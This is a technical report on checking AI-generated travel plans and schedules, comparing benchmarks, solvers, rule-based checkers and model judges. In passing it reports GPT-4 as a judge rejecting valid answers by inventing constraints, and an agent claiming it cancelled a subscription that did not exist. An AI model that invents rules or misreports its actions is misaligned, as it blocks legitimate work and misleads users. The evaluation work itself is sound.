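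Newer models still make these mistakes, although the mix of errors is changing. *FrontierOR* (2026) classified errors in programs that models wrote for large optimisation problems. Wrongly specified constraints were the largest category for Claude Opus 4.6, at 39.1% of its errors. For Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the largest category was faulty implementation, such as undefined variables. These are shares of each model's own errors, so they don't show which model made the fewest.

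### Code that parses and solves but is wrong

Zuo, Velez and colleagues (2025) measured this problem most clearly in *Planetarium*. They asked models to translate descriptions of planning tasks into PDDL, a standard language for stating a planning problem's objects, starting situation and goal. They then compared each translation with a reference, using an algorithm that accepts differently written translations if they mean the same thing.

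Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. About 70% would therefore have led to a plan for the wrong problem. Counting solvable translations as successes would have overstated GPT-4o's accuracy almost fourfold.

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested models newer than GPT-4o on about 60 problems per setting, with up to two repairs each. The system accepted a translation if it had valid syntax, fitted the planning domain, led to a valid plan and passed review by a language model acting as critic. The table shows the results for prompts without worked examples.

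| Model | Planetarium tasks: accepted | Planetarium tasks: equivalent to the reference | Tasks with time or quantities: accepted | Tasks with time or quantities: same structure as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 26.7% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93.2% | 98.3% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 93.3% | 25.0% |

The newest models have nearly closed the gap on Planetarium's tasks. The gap is still wide on tasks with time or quantities, which are closer to scheduling. However, the last column uses a stricter test, which fails any translation whose facts or objective differ from the reference in more than the names of objects. A correct translation can fail this test, so the number of real errors is unknown.

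Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of the critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The critic had accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful translations and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones.

### What an expert-designed translation can achieve

Formalisation can work very well when experts prepare it. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, applied it to TravelPlanner, where a plan has to pass every rule to count. In their system, the model first writes out in ordinary language the steps for setting up the problem. It then turns each step into code, and Z3 searches for a plan. These are the results for 1,000 test requests:

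| Method | Requests that received a plan | Requests whose plan passed every rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 planning directly | 100% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4 with the solver | 91.5% | 90.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus with the solver | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| Mistral-Large with the solver | 69.9% | 67.8% |

The system also fails more safely, since a user who gets no plan at least knows that something is missing. With Claude 3 Opus, 4.6% of requests received no plan and 1.5% received a wrong one. When GPT-4 planned directly, it gave wrong plans for 95.6% of requests.

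Much of this success comes from what the experts supplied:

- Three example requests show how to break the problem into steps. Each has nine sections on subjects such as destinations, dates and transport.
- Code written by people accompanies almost every kind of step.
- Ready-made functions fetch flights, attractions and other data from a database, so the model doesn't have to remember or copy those values.
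- The researchers tuned the prompts on other requests from TravelPlanner's training set.

The third item probably matters a great deal, since Amonkar and colleagues found copying errors among the failures. It also makes the plan only as accurate as the database, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot recognise incorrect information there.

The design does not depend on one exact prompt wording. When GPT-4o paraphrased the whole prompt, including the examples, GPT-4 still passed 86.7% of 180 validation requests, down from 93.3%. The system can also explain why a request is impossible, because Z3 identifies a set of conflicting constraints. On 39 impossible requests for international trips, the model used this information to suggest changes. With simulated users who refused certain changes, it reached a feasible plan 81.6% of the time on average, compared with 25.2% without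 the solver.

Those international requests included new constraints, such as non-stop flights and preferred airlines. The model handled them without new examples, but the researchers had added a few lines to the prompt to describe each one.

An open-ended request has no such description. Someone may ask for a day that doesn't feel rushed or a route without stairs, and the database may have no field for either. The model then has to invent a test or leave the constraint out, and the solver will return a plan either way. *Planning Anything with Rigor*, a later project involving some of the same researchers, notes that task-specific examples and ready-made checks limit how far such systems generalise.

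*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) added detailed constraints in ordinary language to standard planning problems and tested four reasoning models, both as planners and as formalisers. The added constraints consistently halved performance.

### Ways to check a translation

Since solver messages reveal so little, researchers have developed other tests. Each one catches some errors and misses others.

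*HyperLogic* (2026), a set of logic problems in Chinese, requires every substantive claim in a text to be linked to a variable or constraint, or to a note explaining why it has no effect. This would reveal that the model had left out the transfer, but not that it had wrongly set the transfer to 10 minutes, because a link shows only that the code includes the claim in some form. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also checks coverage clause by clause, because models sometimes omit part of a statement.

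**Looking for counterexamples.** Auditors for *HyperLogic* search for a situation that the code allows but the text forbids, such as a lunch at 12:20. To find invented rules, they remove one constraint at a time and see whether new situations become possible. But a constraint that makes no difference isn't necessarily wrong. In the lunch example, removing the restaurant's opening hours changes nothing because the transfer and the train already impose tighter limits.

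ReLoop, a method covered in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, changes a number in a constraint and checks whether the result changes. If a longer transfer doesn't move the earliest lunch, the constraint is missing or the answer is hard-coded. But a transfer wrongly entered as 10 minutes would pass, since raising it to 40 moves lunch from 12:15 to 12:45. ReLoop increased the share of correct programs from 22.6% to 31.1% for Claude Opus, so most were still wrong.

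In *claimcheck* (2026), one model translates the formal version back into English without seeing the original request, and another compares the translation with the request. If the first model had seen the request, it could repeat what the user wanted instead of what the code contains. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) formalises the English translation again and uses an SMT solver to test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. This comparison doesn't rely on a model's judgement, but if the first formal version contains a wrong 10-minute transfer, the second could contain it too, and the solver would not detect the error.

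A result that passes the solver may still need a human audit. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examined 50 reasoning steps that had passed a check with Z3 and judged 46 of the translations faithful, or 92% (95% confidence interval 81.2% to 96.8%). Of the other four, three were stronger than the original claims and one changed the meaning. A schedule with a dozen constraints gives the model many chances to translate one wrongly.

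### Asking users to confirm the rules

Only the user knows what they meant, so some systems show them the translated rules. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes the plan and extracts rules from the request. The model translates the rules into temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time, and then back into ordinary language. The user ticks the correct rules and asks for new versions of the others. A separate program then checks the plan against the approved rules.

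Twelve people tried the full system and versions with parts removed. They rated the full system higher for performance, usefulness and satisfaction than a version without the rule translator. With that version, five participants stopped after at most two attempts because they couldn't correct rules the system had misunderstood. The study measured participants' opinions of the system but did not count how many wrong rules they noticed.

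Users may miss errors because they see a model's paraphrase of the rule and not the rule itself. In VeriPlan's own template, for example, the formula for a dinner party on Wednesday at 18:00 uses an operator that requires only that an event happen at some point in the future. A party on Thursday would satisfy the formula as written. If the screen shows "dinner party on Wednesday at 18:00", the user has no reason to object.

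The successor system, *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), drops the fixed templates and lets users write hard constraints freely. The paper reports that its translator was 83.12% accurate on 36 rules written by participants. This figure is the average character similarity between the model's formula and a researcher's, not the share of rules translated correctly. The score drops if the model uses a longer but harmless label, yet replacing "and" with "or", which can change a rule's meaning, alters only one character.

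Four of the 36 translations left out logical operators. One rule required that the cook get at least one snack during cooking, but the formula required only that the cook get a snack at some time. In 13 cases, the model used the wrong label for an action. If the plan uses a different label, the checker could search for an event that never appears and reject a valid plan.

Reviewing rules is most useful when they concern things the user knows, such as how long they want for lunch. It is much less useful for transfer times, since a traveller new to the city can't tell whether 10 minutes is right. An interface could help by showing where each figure came from and giving examples of what the rules allow. "Lunch could start at 12:15, right after a museum visit that ends at 12:00" is easier to question than a formula or a paraphrase.

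## What rule-based checkers leave unchecked

A solver enforces only the constraints it receives, and a checker written as ordinary code tests only the constraints coded into it. Such a checker gives the same plan the same verdict every time, but it can still pass a plan that no traveller could follow.

There are four common causes. The table applies each one to the lunch that starts at 12:15, 15 minutes too early.

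| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The constraint has no rule | The program has both times and a map, but never compares the gap with the transfer time |
| The output format has no field for it | The plan reaches the program as "museum, restaurant, train", without times |
| The rule uses a crude stand-in | The program tests only whether activities overlap |
| The rule uses a number supplied by the plan | The program adds the plan's own "10-minute transfer" to 12:00 |

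Anyone repairing a checker needs to know why it leaves a constraint unchecked. For example, adding a rule about transfers won't help if the plan has no field for the time of lunch.

### How TravelPlanner checks a plan

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TravelPlanner*, published 1,225 requests for trips between US cities, and researchers still report scores on them. The trips last three, five or seven days and take in one, two or three cities. Each plan goes through five steps:

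1. Request. A simple one might ask for three days in Charlotte, starting from Gulfport, on a budget of $1,800.
2. Planning. The model either collects the data itself with search tools or receives them in the prompt. It then writes a plan as text.
3. Structuring. GPT-4-Turbo turns the text into a record with eight fields per day: day number, current city, transport, breakfast, attractions, lunch, dinner and accommodation.
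4. Checking. A program applies eight "commonsense" rules and up to five "hard" rules.
5. Scoring. The final pass rate is the share of requests whose plan passes every rule that applies.

In step 3, GPT-4-Turbo is instructed not only to copy but also to make sure that the current city agrees with the transport details. If the planning model wrote the wrong city, GPT-4-Turbo could correct the mistake before the program checks the plan.

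These are the rules in step 4:

| Rule | What the plan must do |
|---|---|
| *Commonsense* | |
| Within sandbox | Use only information from the database |
| Complete information | Leave out nothing essential, such as a night's accommodation |
| Within current city | Keep each day's activities in that day's city or cities |
| Reasonable city route | Change cities in a sensible order |
| Diverse restaurants | Never repeat a restaurant |
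| Diverse attractions | Never repeat an attraction |
| Non-conflicting transport | Avoid combinations such as flying and driving one's own car |
| Minimum nights | Stay as long as the accommodation requires |
| *Hard* | |
| Budget | Stay within the total budget |
| Room rule | Respect needs such as bringing pets or children |
| Room type | Book the kind of room requested |
| Cuisine | Include the cuisines requested |
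| Transport | Avoid flights or self-driving if the user rules them out |

"Hard constraint" here means only a constraint that the user asked for. A missing night's accommodation would ruin a trip as surely as an overspent budget, but it counts as breaking a commonsense constraint.

The rules that the program does check are hard to satisfy all at once. When GPT-4-Turbo received all the data in the prompt, its plans for the 1,000 test requests passed 80.6% of the individual commonsense checks. Only 15.2% of the plans passed all the commonsense checks, and 4.4% passed every check in the program.

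### The timing that TravelPlanner does not test

The minimum-nights rule is the only one that measures a length of time, and it counts whole nights. The next table compares the timing constraints of an ordinary day with what TravelPlanner records.

| Constraint | In the structured plan | In the database |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | No visit times | No opening hours |
| Minimum length of a visit | No visit times | No visit lengths |
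| Booked slot at a museum or restaurant | No visit times | No slots |
| Travel within a city | No visit times | Journeys between cities only |
| Flight or drive fitting around the day's activities | Flight number or driving route | Flight times and driving times |

Suppose the day with the museum and the lunch is the last day of a TravelPlanner trip, and a flight replaces the train because the database has no trains. The structured record lists the museum under attractions, the restaurant under lunch and the flight under transport. If both places exist in the right city and the prices fit the budget, the plan passes with lunch at 12:15.

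Plans with lunch at 12:30 or 17:00 also pass, because all three plans produce the same record. The program can't distinguish the valid plan from the invalid ones, and neither could any rule added after the structuring step. The *TravelPlanner Leaderboard*, which accepts plans already in structured form, also has no field for visit times.

The database does hold flights' departure and arrival times, and the program could look them up by flight number, but none of the 13 rules compares a flight's time with the day's activities. Xie and colleagues describe a plan with an 08:20 flight out of Houston, followed by a museum, a park and lunch in Houston, which they call illogical. The current-city rule doesn't catch the error, because Houston is one of that day's two cities.

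The same gap affects the reference plans. One seven-day plan starts with a drive of 19 hours and 21 minutes from Indianapolis to Grand Junction, Colorado, followed by dinner there. To eat at 20:00, the travellers would have to leave by 02:39 and drive without stopping, even though they gain two hours by crossing time zones.

The last day of that plan has breakfast in Denver and then a drive back to Indianapolis, which the plan itself lists as 15 hours and 37 minutes. The party would have to leave Denver by 06:23 to get home before the trip's final date ends. A graduate student wrote this plan, it had to pass the program's checks, and the researchers reviewed it.

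Other researchers sometimes describe these checks as broader than they are. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) gives "spatial and temporal consistency" as examples of what the commonsense pass rate measures, and *HiMAP-Travel* includes temporal consistency among the constraints left to the evaluator. The term "temporal consistency" is fair if it refers to the order of cities and the number of nights, but it could mislead readers into thinking that the hours have been checked too.

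### Rules that only approximate a constraint

*TripCraft* (Chaudhuri, Purkar and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing times. Its 1,000 requests cover 140 US cities, and every plan must list its places in order with start and end times, so the program can read that a lunch is scheduled for 12:15.

The rules make limited use of those times. Meals must be at least four hours apart, and each day must begin and end at the accommodation, except on the day of departure. There must also be an "adequate" gap between a flight's arrival and check-in, and between check-out and departure. None of the listed rules covers opening hours or travel time between activities.

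The gap between check-out and departure is a crude measure of whether travellers can catch their flight, because they may go somewhere in between. In one annotated plan, they leave their accommodation in Houston at 07:00, have breakfast at a restaurant from 07:15 to 07:45 and take a flight at 08:15. The flight leaves 75 minutes after check-out, but they have only 30 minutes after breakfast to get to the airport, pass security and board. *TRIP-Bench* (2026) sets the buffer for flights at 1.5 to 2.5 hours.

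Chaudhuri and colleagues also present a model's plan as an example of accurate timing. The plan ends a visit to a zoo in Fort Wayne 46 minutes before the flight home.

Their measure of travel efficiency is also a proxy, based on the distance d from each place to the nearest public transport stop. Up to 5 km, the score is 1 − 0.5 × (d / 5 km), so a museum and a restaurant that are each 200 metres from a stop both score 0.98, whether the journey between them takes five minutes or an hour and a half.

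A fixed gap is simpler still. According to Zhang, Ye and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap to Trustworthy LLM Agents*, a benchmark called RETAIL enforces 30 minutes between activities. If that is a minimum, it happens to give the right answer for the 12:15 lunch, since the transfer and buffer add up to exactly 30 minutes. It fails elsewhere on the same day:

- Lunch could end at 14:50 and pass. The journey to the station takes 30 minutes, so the traveller would arrive just as the 15:20 train leaves.
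- Lunch at a café inside the museum could not start at 12:10, although the traveller would only have to walk downstairs. This would be a false reject.

A rule in *VeriTrip* requires the last activity to end at or before the final departure. It would catch the lunch in Houston after an 08:20 flight, but on its own it would accept a lunch that ends at the moment the train departs. The opening-hours measure used by Chen and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it counts only visits that fall wholly outside opening hours and misses those that fall partly outside.

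Scoring plans with points and thresholds can turn a definite limit into a soft one. In *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*, Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues (2026) built a deterministic evaluator to decide whether their system should keep revising a plan. To pass, a plan needs at least 75 points out of 100 overall and at least 60 on each of five dimensions. On the budget dimension, a plan that costs exactly the budget gets 90 points, and one that goes more than 30% over gets none. If the points fall evenly in between, a plan 10% over budget still gets the 60 points it needs on that dimension.

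The same evaluator judges time by comparing the day's totals with a target of eight hours of activities and two hours of travel. Totals say nothing about whether the activities fit together. (The evaluator only guides revision. For their published results, Nimasha and colleagues used TravelPlanner's own measures.)

### Numbers supplied by the plan

TravelPlanner's program looks up the price of each flight, meal and room in the database instead of taking it from the plan, then adds up the cost. A low total stated in the plan therefore gives a model no advantage.

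An item that the program can't find in its lookup adds nothing to the total, so an invented hotel counts as free under the budget rule. The sandbox rule has to detect that the hotel is invented. Passing the budget rule alone is therefore weak evidence that the trip is affordable.

*GroupTravelBench* (2026), which covers trips for several people, applies nine deterministic checks. One requires a feasible journey on foot, by taxi or by public transport between consecutive activities in a city. That check would catch the invented 10-minute transfer only if the program took the journey time from a map.

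TripCraft raises the same question, because its plans state the nearest stop to each place and how far away it is. TripCraft also has a database of nearest stops, and a program can detect a made-up distance only by checking the plan against that database.

Code can also differ from the rule it is meant to apply. When a user rules out driving, TravelPlanner's program searches the transport field for "Self-driving", but the term is in lower case in the leaderboard's instructions. Unless another step changes the capitalization first, a plan that follows the instructions could include a drive the user had ruled out and still pass this rule. A list of the rules wouldn't show this mismatch, which is a good reason to test a checker on plans with known errors.

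### How the test sets compare

Zhang and colleagues reviewed ten travel-planning benchmarks and rated how fully each one handles constraints on time and place. Only one had full support, four had partial support, and five, including TravelPlanner and NATURAL PLAN, had none.

The table shows TravelPlanner, the set with full support and three of the four sets with partial support. The last column applies to a plan with no other errors.

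| Test set | Rating | Rule on the time between activities | Lunch at 12:15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | None | None | Passes |
| TripCraft | Partial | Gaps between meals and around flights | Passes |
| TripTide | Partial | Same design as TripCraft | Passes |
| RETAIL | Partial | Fixed 30-minute gap | Fails |
| ChinaTravel | Full | Continuity of time and place, without conflicts | Fails, if the travel data are correct |

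The entries for TripTide, RETAIL and ChinaTravel are based on descriptions by Zhang and colleagues. *TripScore* (2025), the fourth set with partial support, relies on a model judge to assess timing.

Several test sets from 2026 check more than most of these. *GroupTravelBench* and *TRIP-Bench* both require visits to fall within opening hours and account for local travel. Qi and colleagues check opening hours and travel times in TREK. The narrow checks are mostly in older test sets, but researchers still use them.

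### Constraints written as code in ChinaTravel

Even a checker with a rule for every museum transfer would not check what individual users ask for. According to *ChinaTravel*, existing test sets mostly limit users to a fixed list of constraints, whereas real requests combine needs in many ways and often leave them implicit. TravelPlanner, for example, lets users limit the total budget but not the cost of meals.

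ChinaTravel uses a domain-specific language, a small programming language made for one purpose. Annotators write each constraint as a short piece of Python that a program can run on the finished plan. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a traveller who wants to spend no more than 1,000 yuan on dining. In this style, the rule could look as follows, with function names simplified for illustration:

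```
total = 0
for a in activities(plan):
    if kind(a) in ["breakfast", "lunch", "dinner"]:
        total = total + cost(a)
passed = (total <= 1000)
```

The program finds the meals among the activities, adds up their costs and compares the total with the limit. The same building blocks can express very different requests without anyone adding a new category to the benchmark. For "arrive in Beijing before 13:00", a rule would find the journey to Beijing and compare its arrival time with 13:00.

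The other causes of leniency remain despite this flexibility. The dining rule needs a cost for every meal, and it is safe only if `cost(a)` comes from the source data or another rule has checked the plan's price against that data. Somebody also has to translate each request into a rule correctly, which is much harder for a wish such as "kid-friendly" than for a spending limit.

### What full travel-time checking costs

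To check travel properly, a checker needs a journey time for every pair of places that might appear consecutively in a plan. With n places, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of places roughly quadruples the data.

TravelPlanner's database lists 19,919 attractions, restaurants and places to stay in 312 cities, or about 64 per city. If they were spread evenly, each city would have about 2,000 pairs of places, for a total of about 625,000 across all the cities. The existing table of driving times and distances between cities has 17,603 entries.

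This matters most when a model has to plan without tools, because the prompt must contain everything the model might need. A trip to three cities would need about 6,000 journey times, and more if the journey back takes a different time or the user can choose between walking and a taxi. Zhang and colleagues report that the travel data often exceed the amount of text a model can take in, and give this as one of the main reasons ChinaTravel can't be used directly for planning without tools.

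Finer time steps make a plan harder to find. TravelPlanner assigns activities to days, while a real schedule needs hours and minutes. With 15-minute steps, five activities in one day have 96 possible starting times each, which gives about 8 billion combinations. With one-minute steps, there are about 6 × 10¹⁵. A good solver rules out most of these without trying them, but the search still becomes harder.

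Both costs are lower when checking a finished plan. A day with five activities has four journeys between them, so the checker needs only four travel times and can test each with one addition and one comparison. It could look them up as needed and store the answers to check later plans against the same figures. The cost of full travel data is a good reason to give models a search tool, but a weaker reason to leave travel times unchecked.

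### Why designers chose narrower checks

Designers had other reasons for leaving timing out, and some were good ones at the time.

Real timetables and prices change, so two models tested a month apart could face different tasks. Xie and colleagues gave every model the same fixed database so that scores could be compared. They also had people write a reference plan for each request to show that it could be solved under the rules.

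Adding a rule about travel time within a city would have meant replacing much of the TravelPlanner database, because TravelPlanner took restaurants and accommodation from existing collections and assigned them to cities at random. In one example plan, travellers stay in Charlotte in a room whose name places it in Bushwick, a neighbourhood of New York. The room has no real location in Charlotte, so there is no correct walking time from it to a museum.

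Chaudhuri and colleagues used real locations, but their data had other gaps. Public transport data limited them to 140 cities. Their accommodation data did not include minimum stays, so they dropped TravelPlanner's minimum-nights rule. They also left concerts and other events out of the timed list of places because they lacked structured data on their times. Their distance table has 19,460 entries, which is exactly 140 × 139. That matches one entry for each direction between each pair of cities and none for journeys within a city.

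Benchmark tasks had to be manageable for both annotators and models. More detailed plans take longer to prepare. Annotators needed about 12 minutes for a TravelPlanner plan and about 30 for a TripCraft plan, which includes times and an order of visits. In 2024, GPT-4-Turbo passed 0.6% of TravelPlanner's test requests when it had to collect the data itself. Stricter rules could only have lowered that figure, making it even harder to tell which of two models was better.

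That last reason no longer holds. Once systems pass half or more of the requests, untested conditions could account for many of the remaining failures.

### What a high TravelPlanner score means in 2026

The final pass rate has risen a long way since 2024:

| System | Requests | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, collecting the data itself (2024) | 1,000 test | 0.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with the data supplied (2024) | 1,000 test | 4.4% |
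| ATLAS, several agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Test | 35% |
| HiMAP-Travel, several agents using Qwen3-8B (2026) | Test | 52.65% |
| AutoRefine (2026) | 180 validation | 80.56% |

The figures for ATLAS and HiMAP-Travel come from *HiMAP-Travel*. *AutoRefine* (2026) describes a system that gives an agent reusable skills, specialised subagents and rules. Without the skills, the system's pass rate fell to 60.56%. The rows differ in models, tools and requests, so they show a trend but should not be used to rank the systems. Systems that pair a model with a solver had already exceeded 90% in 2024.

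GPT-4o, an older model, also improves with repeated revision. Nimasha and colleagues report a rise from 20% to 45%, but in another comparison they give 25% for what appears to be the same unrevised baseline, so the gain may be closer to 20 points than 25.

A high score is evidence that a system can keep track of a budget over several days, use places that exist in the database, follow room rules and minimum stays, and bring the travellers home. Earlier models failed at these things. When supplied with the data, GPT-4-Turbo met the minimum-nights rule on only 29% to 37% of test requests, depending on difficulty.

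Some of the improvement may come from designing systems around the known rules. During planning, the program in HiMAP-Travel blocks any choice that would exceed the budget, repeat a venue or mix incompatible transport. A travel company might sensibly do the same, but there is no reason to expect that blocking these choices will also improve how plans handle opening hours or transfers.

The *TravelPlanner Leaderboard* bans putting handwritten hints about the commonsense rules into prompts, along with other strategies that work only for this benchmark. A score published in a paper may come from a system that did not follow those terms.

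A high score doesn't show whether a traveller could follow the plan hour by hour, because the checker doesn't verify the plan's timing constraints.

A stricter test suggests how much this might matter. Qi and colleagues found that GPT-5.6, the strongest model they tested, produced a fully feasible plan on 46.2% of the 533 TREK tasks that have a solution. Its plans were physically executable on 86.3% of tasks but met all of the traveller's stated and implied needs on only 50.7%, so unmet needs were a bigger problem than impossible logistics. The median model produced a fully feasible plan on 6.6% of tasks.

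Subtracting these figures from a TravelPlanner score would be wrong because the tasks and systems differ. Measuring how many plans that pass TravelPlanner would also pass a timing check requires getting visit times from the systems, finding the missing opening hours and locations, and checking the plans again.

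## Language models as judges of plans

Rules cannot measure whether a day feels rushed, and nobody can write rules in advance for everything a traveller might ask. Some developers therefore use another language model, called a model judge, to check plans. A judge can read almost any plan in any format, but it makes mistakes and can only check the plan against the information it has.

### What a judge receives and returns

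A judge needs some material, a question about it and a form for the answer. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, describe a travel-planning system with a typical judge, which they call the Checker. It receives:

- the traveller's request
- the search results that the planner used
- a list of constraints drawn up by another model
- earlier plans and the objections to them
- the new plan.

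The judge is prompted to check whether every detail comes from the search results, whether anything is missing and whether the plan obeys the constraints. It returns "valid", "invalid" or "unsatisfiable" (no plan is possible without more data), with reasons unless the answer is "valid". Other judges return a score or a confidence level.

Developers use judges in three main ways. The table applies each one to the plan with the invented 10-minute transfer before lunch.

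| Use | What the judge can compare the plan with | Result for the invented transfer |
|---|---|---|
| The planner checks its own plan | The request and its own memory | Passes, unless the model doubts its own figure |
| A second model checks the plan | The request and the second model's memory | Passes, unless the second model knows the area |
| A judge consults source data | A map, timetable or booking page | Fails, if the judge looks up the transfer and reads it correctly |

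A judge that receives only the plan has nothing to compare the 10 minutes with, and the plan's own arithmetic is correct.

In another town, where the restaurant really is 10 minutes from the museum, the same plan would be valid. The judge would receive exactly the same text for both towns, so only by chance could it pass the plan in one and fail it in the other. A stricter prompt won't help, because the text would still be the same for both towns.

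If a plan uses real place names, a judge may be able to estimate the distance between two places from its training data. But tests by Chen and colleagues showed that journey times produced this way are unreliable, and the training data can't include which slots sold out this morning.

Access to the data helps only if the judge uses it. The planners that Qi and colleagues tested often ignored their travel-time tool, and a judge with a map could ignore the map too.

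### GPT-4 checking its own plans

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) reported an early test of self-checking on 100 problems from the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld. GPT-4 wrote a plan for each problem and then, under a separate prompt, judged whether the plan was correct. If it rejected the plan, its objections went back to the planner for another attempt, up to 15 times. The validator VAL then checked the last plan for each problem.

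| | GPT-4 approved | GPT-4 rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid plans | 54 | 1 | 55 |
| Invalid plans | 38 | 7 | 45 |

GPT-4 approved almost every valid plan, but it also approved 38 of the 45 invalid ones, a false-accept rate of 84%. Only 54 of the 92 plans it approved (59%) were valid.

The 84% figure overstates how often GPT-4 would approve an invalid plan picked at random. The process stopped at the first approval, so the table leaves out most of the plans that GPT-4 rejected.

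The paper's other figures give a lower limit on the false-accept rate. GPT-4 wrote an average of 3.48 plans per problem, or about 348 in total, and rejected about 256 of them. If all but one of the rejected plans were invalid, there were 293 invalid plans in total, and GPT-4 approved 38 of them, or 13%. The false-accept rate over all the plans is therefore between 13% and 84%.

Self-checking raised the share of problems solved from 40% to 55%, though some of the gain may come from having more attempts. The same planner solved 88% with VAL as the checker.

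### When judges reject valid answers

A later study, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), found the opposite error. It tested GPT-4's verdicts on four kinds of problem, using 4,100 proposed answers for Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, and 500 for each of the other three.

| Problem | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Accuracy |
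|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 87.0% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 72.4% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 71.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld (the same puzzle with obscured wording) | 0.5% | 97.1% | 79.6% |

Graph colouring is similar to exam timetabling. If each dot is an exam, each colour is a time slot, and each line joins two exams with a student in common, then a valid colouring is a timetable without clashes. As a judge, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings. In its explanations it often cited lines that were not in the graph, so it was inventing constraints itself.

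Accuracy hides this failure because most of the proposed answers were wrong. A checker that rejected everything would have scored 76.4% on graph colouring, better than GPT-4, and 79.4% on Mystery Blocksworld, with one fewer correct answer than GPT-4.

False rejects also harmed planning. On graph colouring, GPT-4 solved 16% of problems in a single attempt but only 2% when it checked its own work, because it rejected correct answers, tried again and often ended with a wrong one.

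Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so these results should not be used to estimate how well a current model would judge a plan. They are still a good reason to measure false accepts and false rejects separately.

### Seeing the final reply or every step

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested whether a judge does better when it can see how an agent reached its answer. The test used a simulated customer-support desk rather than schedules, and the judges were two small open models from 2024. The design is still useful because Mohammadi planted every error, so the correct verdict was always known.

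A script produced correct runs in which an agent looked up an order, read the refund policy, checked eligibility and replied to the customer. A program then made copies with one error each, such as skipping the eligibility check or adding an unsupported promise. The final set had 300 faulty runs and 100 correct ones.

| Checker | False-accept rate | False-reject rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, shown the request and final reply | 38.7% | 33% |
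| Qwen2.5 14B, told to check every step | 14.3% | 0% |
| The same, by majority vote of three | 15.7% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to check every step | 1.0% | 100% |
| Eight fixed rules | 33.3% | 0% |

Llama failed nearly every run, whether or not it was correct. Its low false-accept rate is therefore worthless.

The reply-only judge's failure rates also make it seem better at detecting errors than it was. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply was word for word the same as in the correct version. The judge marked between 34% and 76% of these runs as failures, depending on the type of error, but it marked the matching correct runs as failures just as often, so it had not detected the errors. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the failure rate on correct runs from the rate on faulty runs, a measure called paired discrimination, which is zero for these errors.

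Skipping an eligibility check is similar to leaving a constraint unverified. A judge needs to see the planner's tool calls to distinguish an itinerary based on a lucky guess from one based on a map, because the two itineraries look the same.

The judge did not reliably check the agent's reply even when it could see the agent's steps. Of 50 replies with an invented promise, the step-checking judge caught nine, and eight of those nine replies contained the same sentence about a voucher. In one case the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the data. The judge went through all six steps, found them in order and passed the run with 92% confidence. An itinerary with an invented closing time could pass the same way if the judge focuses on whether the planner called the right tools.

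The wording of the task also mattered. When the judge saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on the 200 runs with unchanged replies fell from 1.00 to 0.69. A majority vote of three tripled the cost without a measurable gain, because the three votes mostly missed the same errors.

### A model checker for itineraries

The ATLAS experiments are closer to scheduling and use newer models than GPT-4. Choi and colleagues ran it on TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests with Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied how many times the Checker could send a plan back.

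| Maximum number of checks | Plans that passed all of TravelPlanner's rules |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17.8% |
| 1 | 29.4% |
| 3 | 31.1% |
| 5 | 32.2% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 20.6% for the version without checks.) One round of criticism clearly helped, but later rounds added little. When the system could also search for more data after a failed plan, the pass rate reached 44.4%.

The paper does not report the Checker's error rates, but the Checker evidently approved some invalid plans. The system finished most requests well before it ran out of checks, which suggests that the Checker had approved those plans, yet fewer than half of all final plans passed TravelPlanner's rules.

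Some of these failures occurred because the system's list of constraints omitted TravelPlanner's rules against repeating a restaurant or combining flights with driving, not because the Checker malfunctioned. When the researchers added those two rules, the pass rate rose to 59.4%. The remaining errors included illogical routes between cities and invented details.

One of the paper's examples includes both an overly strict objection from the Checker and a sensible one. A group planned to drive from Charlotte to Hilton Head and back. The Checker rejected the return drive because the search results listed the road in only one direction, which is arguably a false reject. The planner replaced the return drive with a flight, and the Checker then flagged that the group would leave their car behind.

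Timing gets much less attention. The prompt for the model that lists constraints tells it not to consider "whether the schedule is practical enough for the user to pull off". The Checker's prompt adds that "small variations in travel time should not be a major point of criticism". These instructions suit TravelPlanner, which doesn't test times within a day, but they could let a 15-minute error through.

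An example plan for California shows the consequences. On the fifth day, the traveller has breakfast in San Francisco, visits Alcatraz (an island reached by ferry), and takes an 11:00 flight to San Diego.

### LLM-Modulo: a model proposes and other programs check

Stechly and colleagues recommend a different division of work, known as LLM-Modulo. A language model suggests plans, and external checkers, called critics, decide whether to accept them. In practice there may be several critics, each responsible for part of the problem:

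1. The model proposes a plan.
2. Each critic tests the plan against the constraints it covers.
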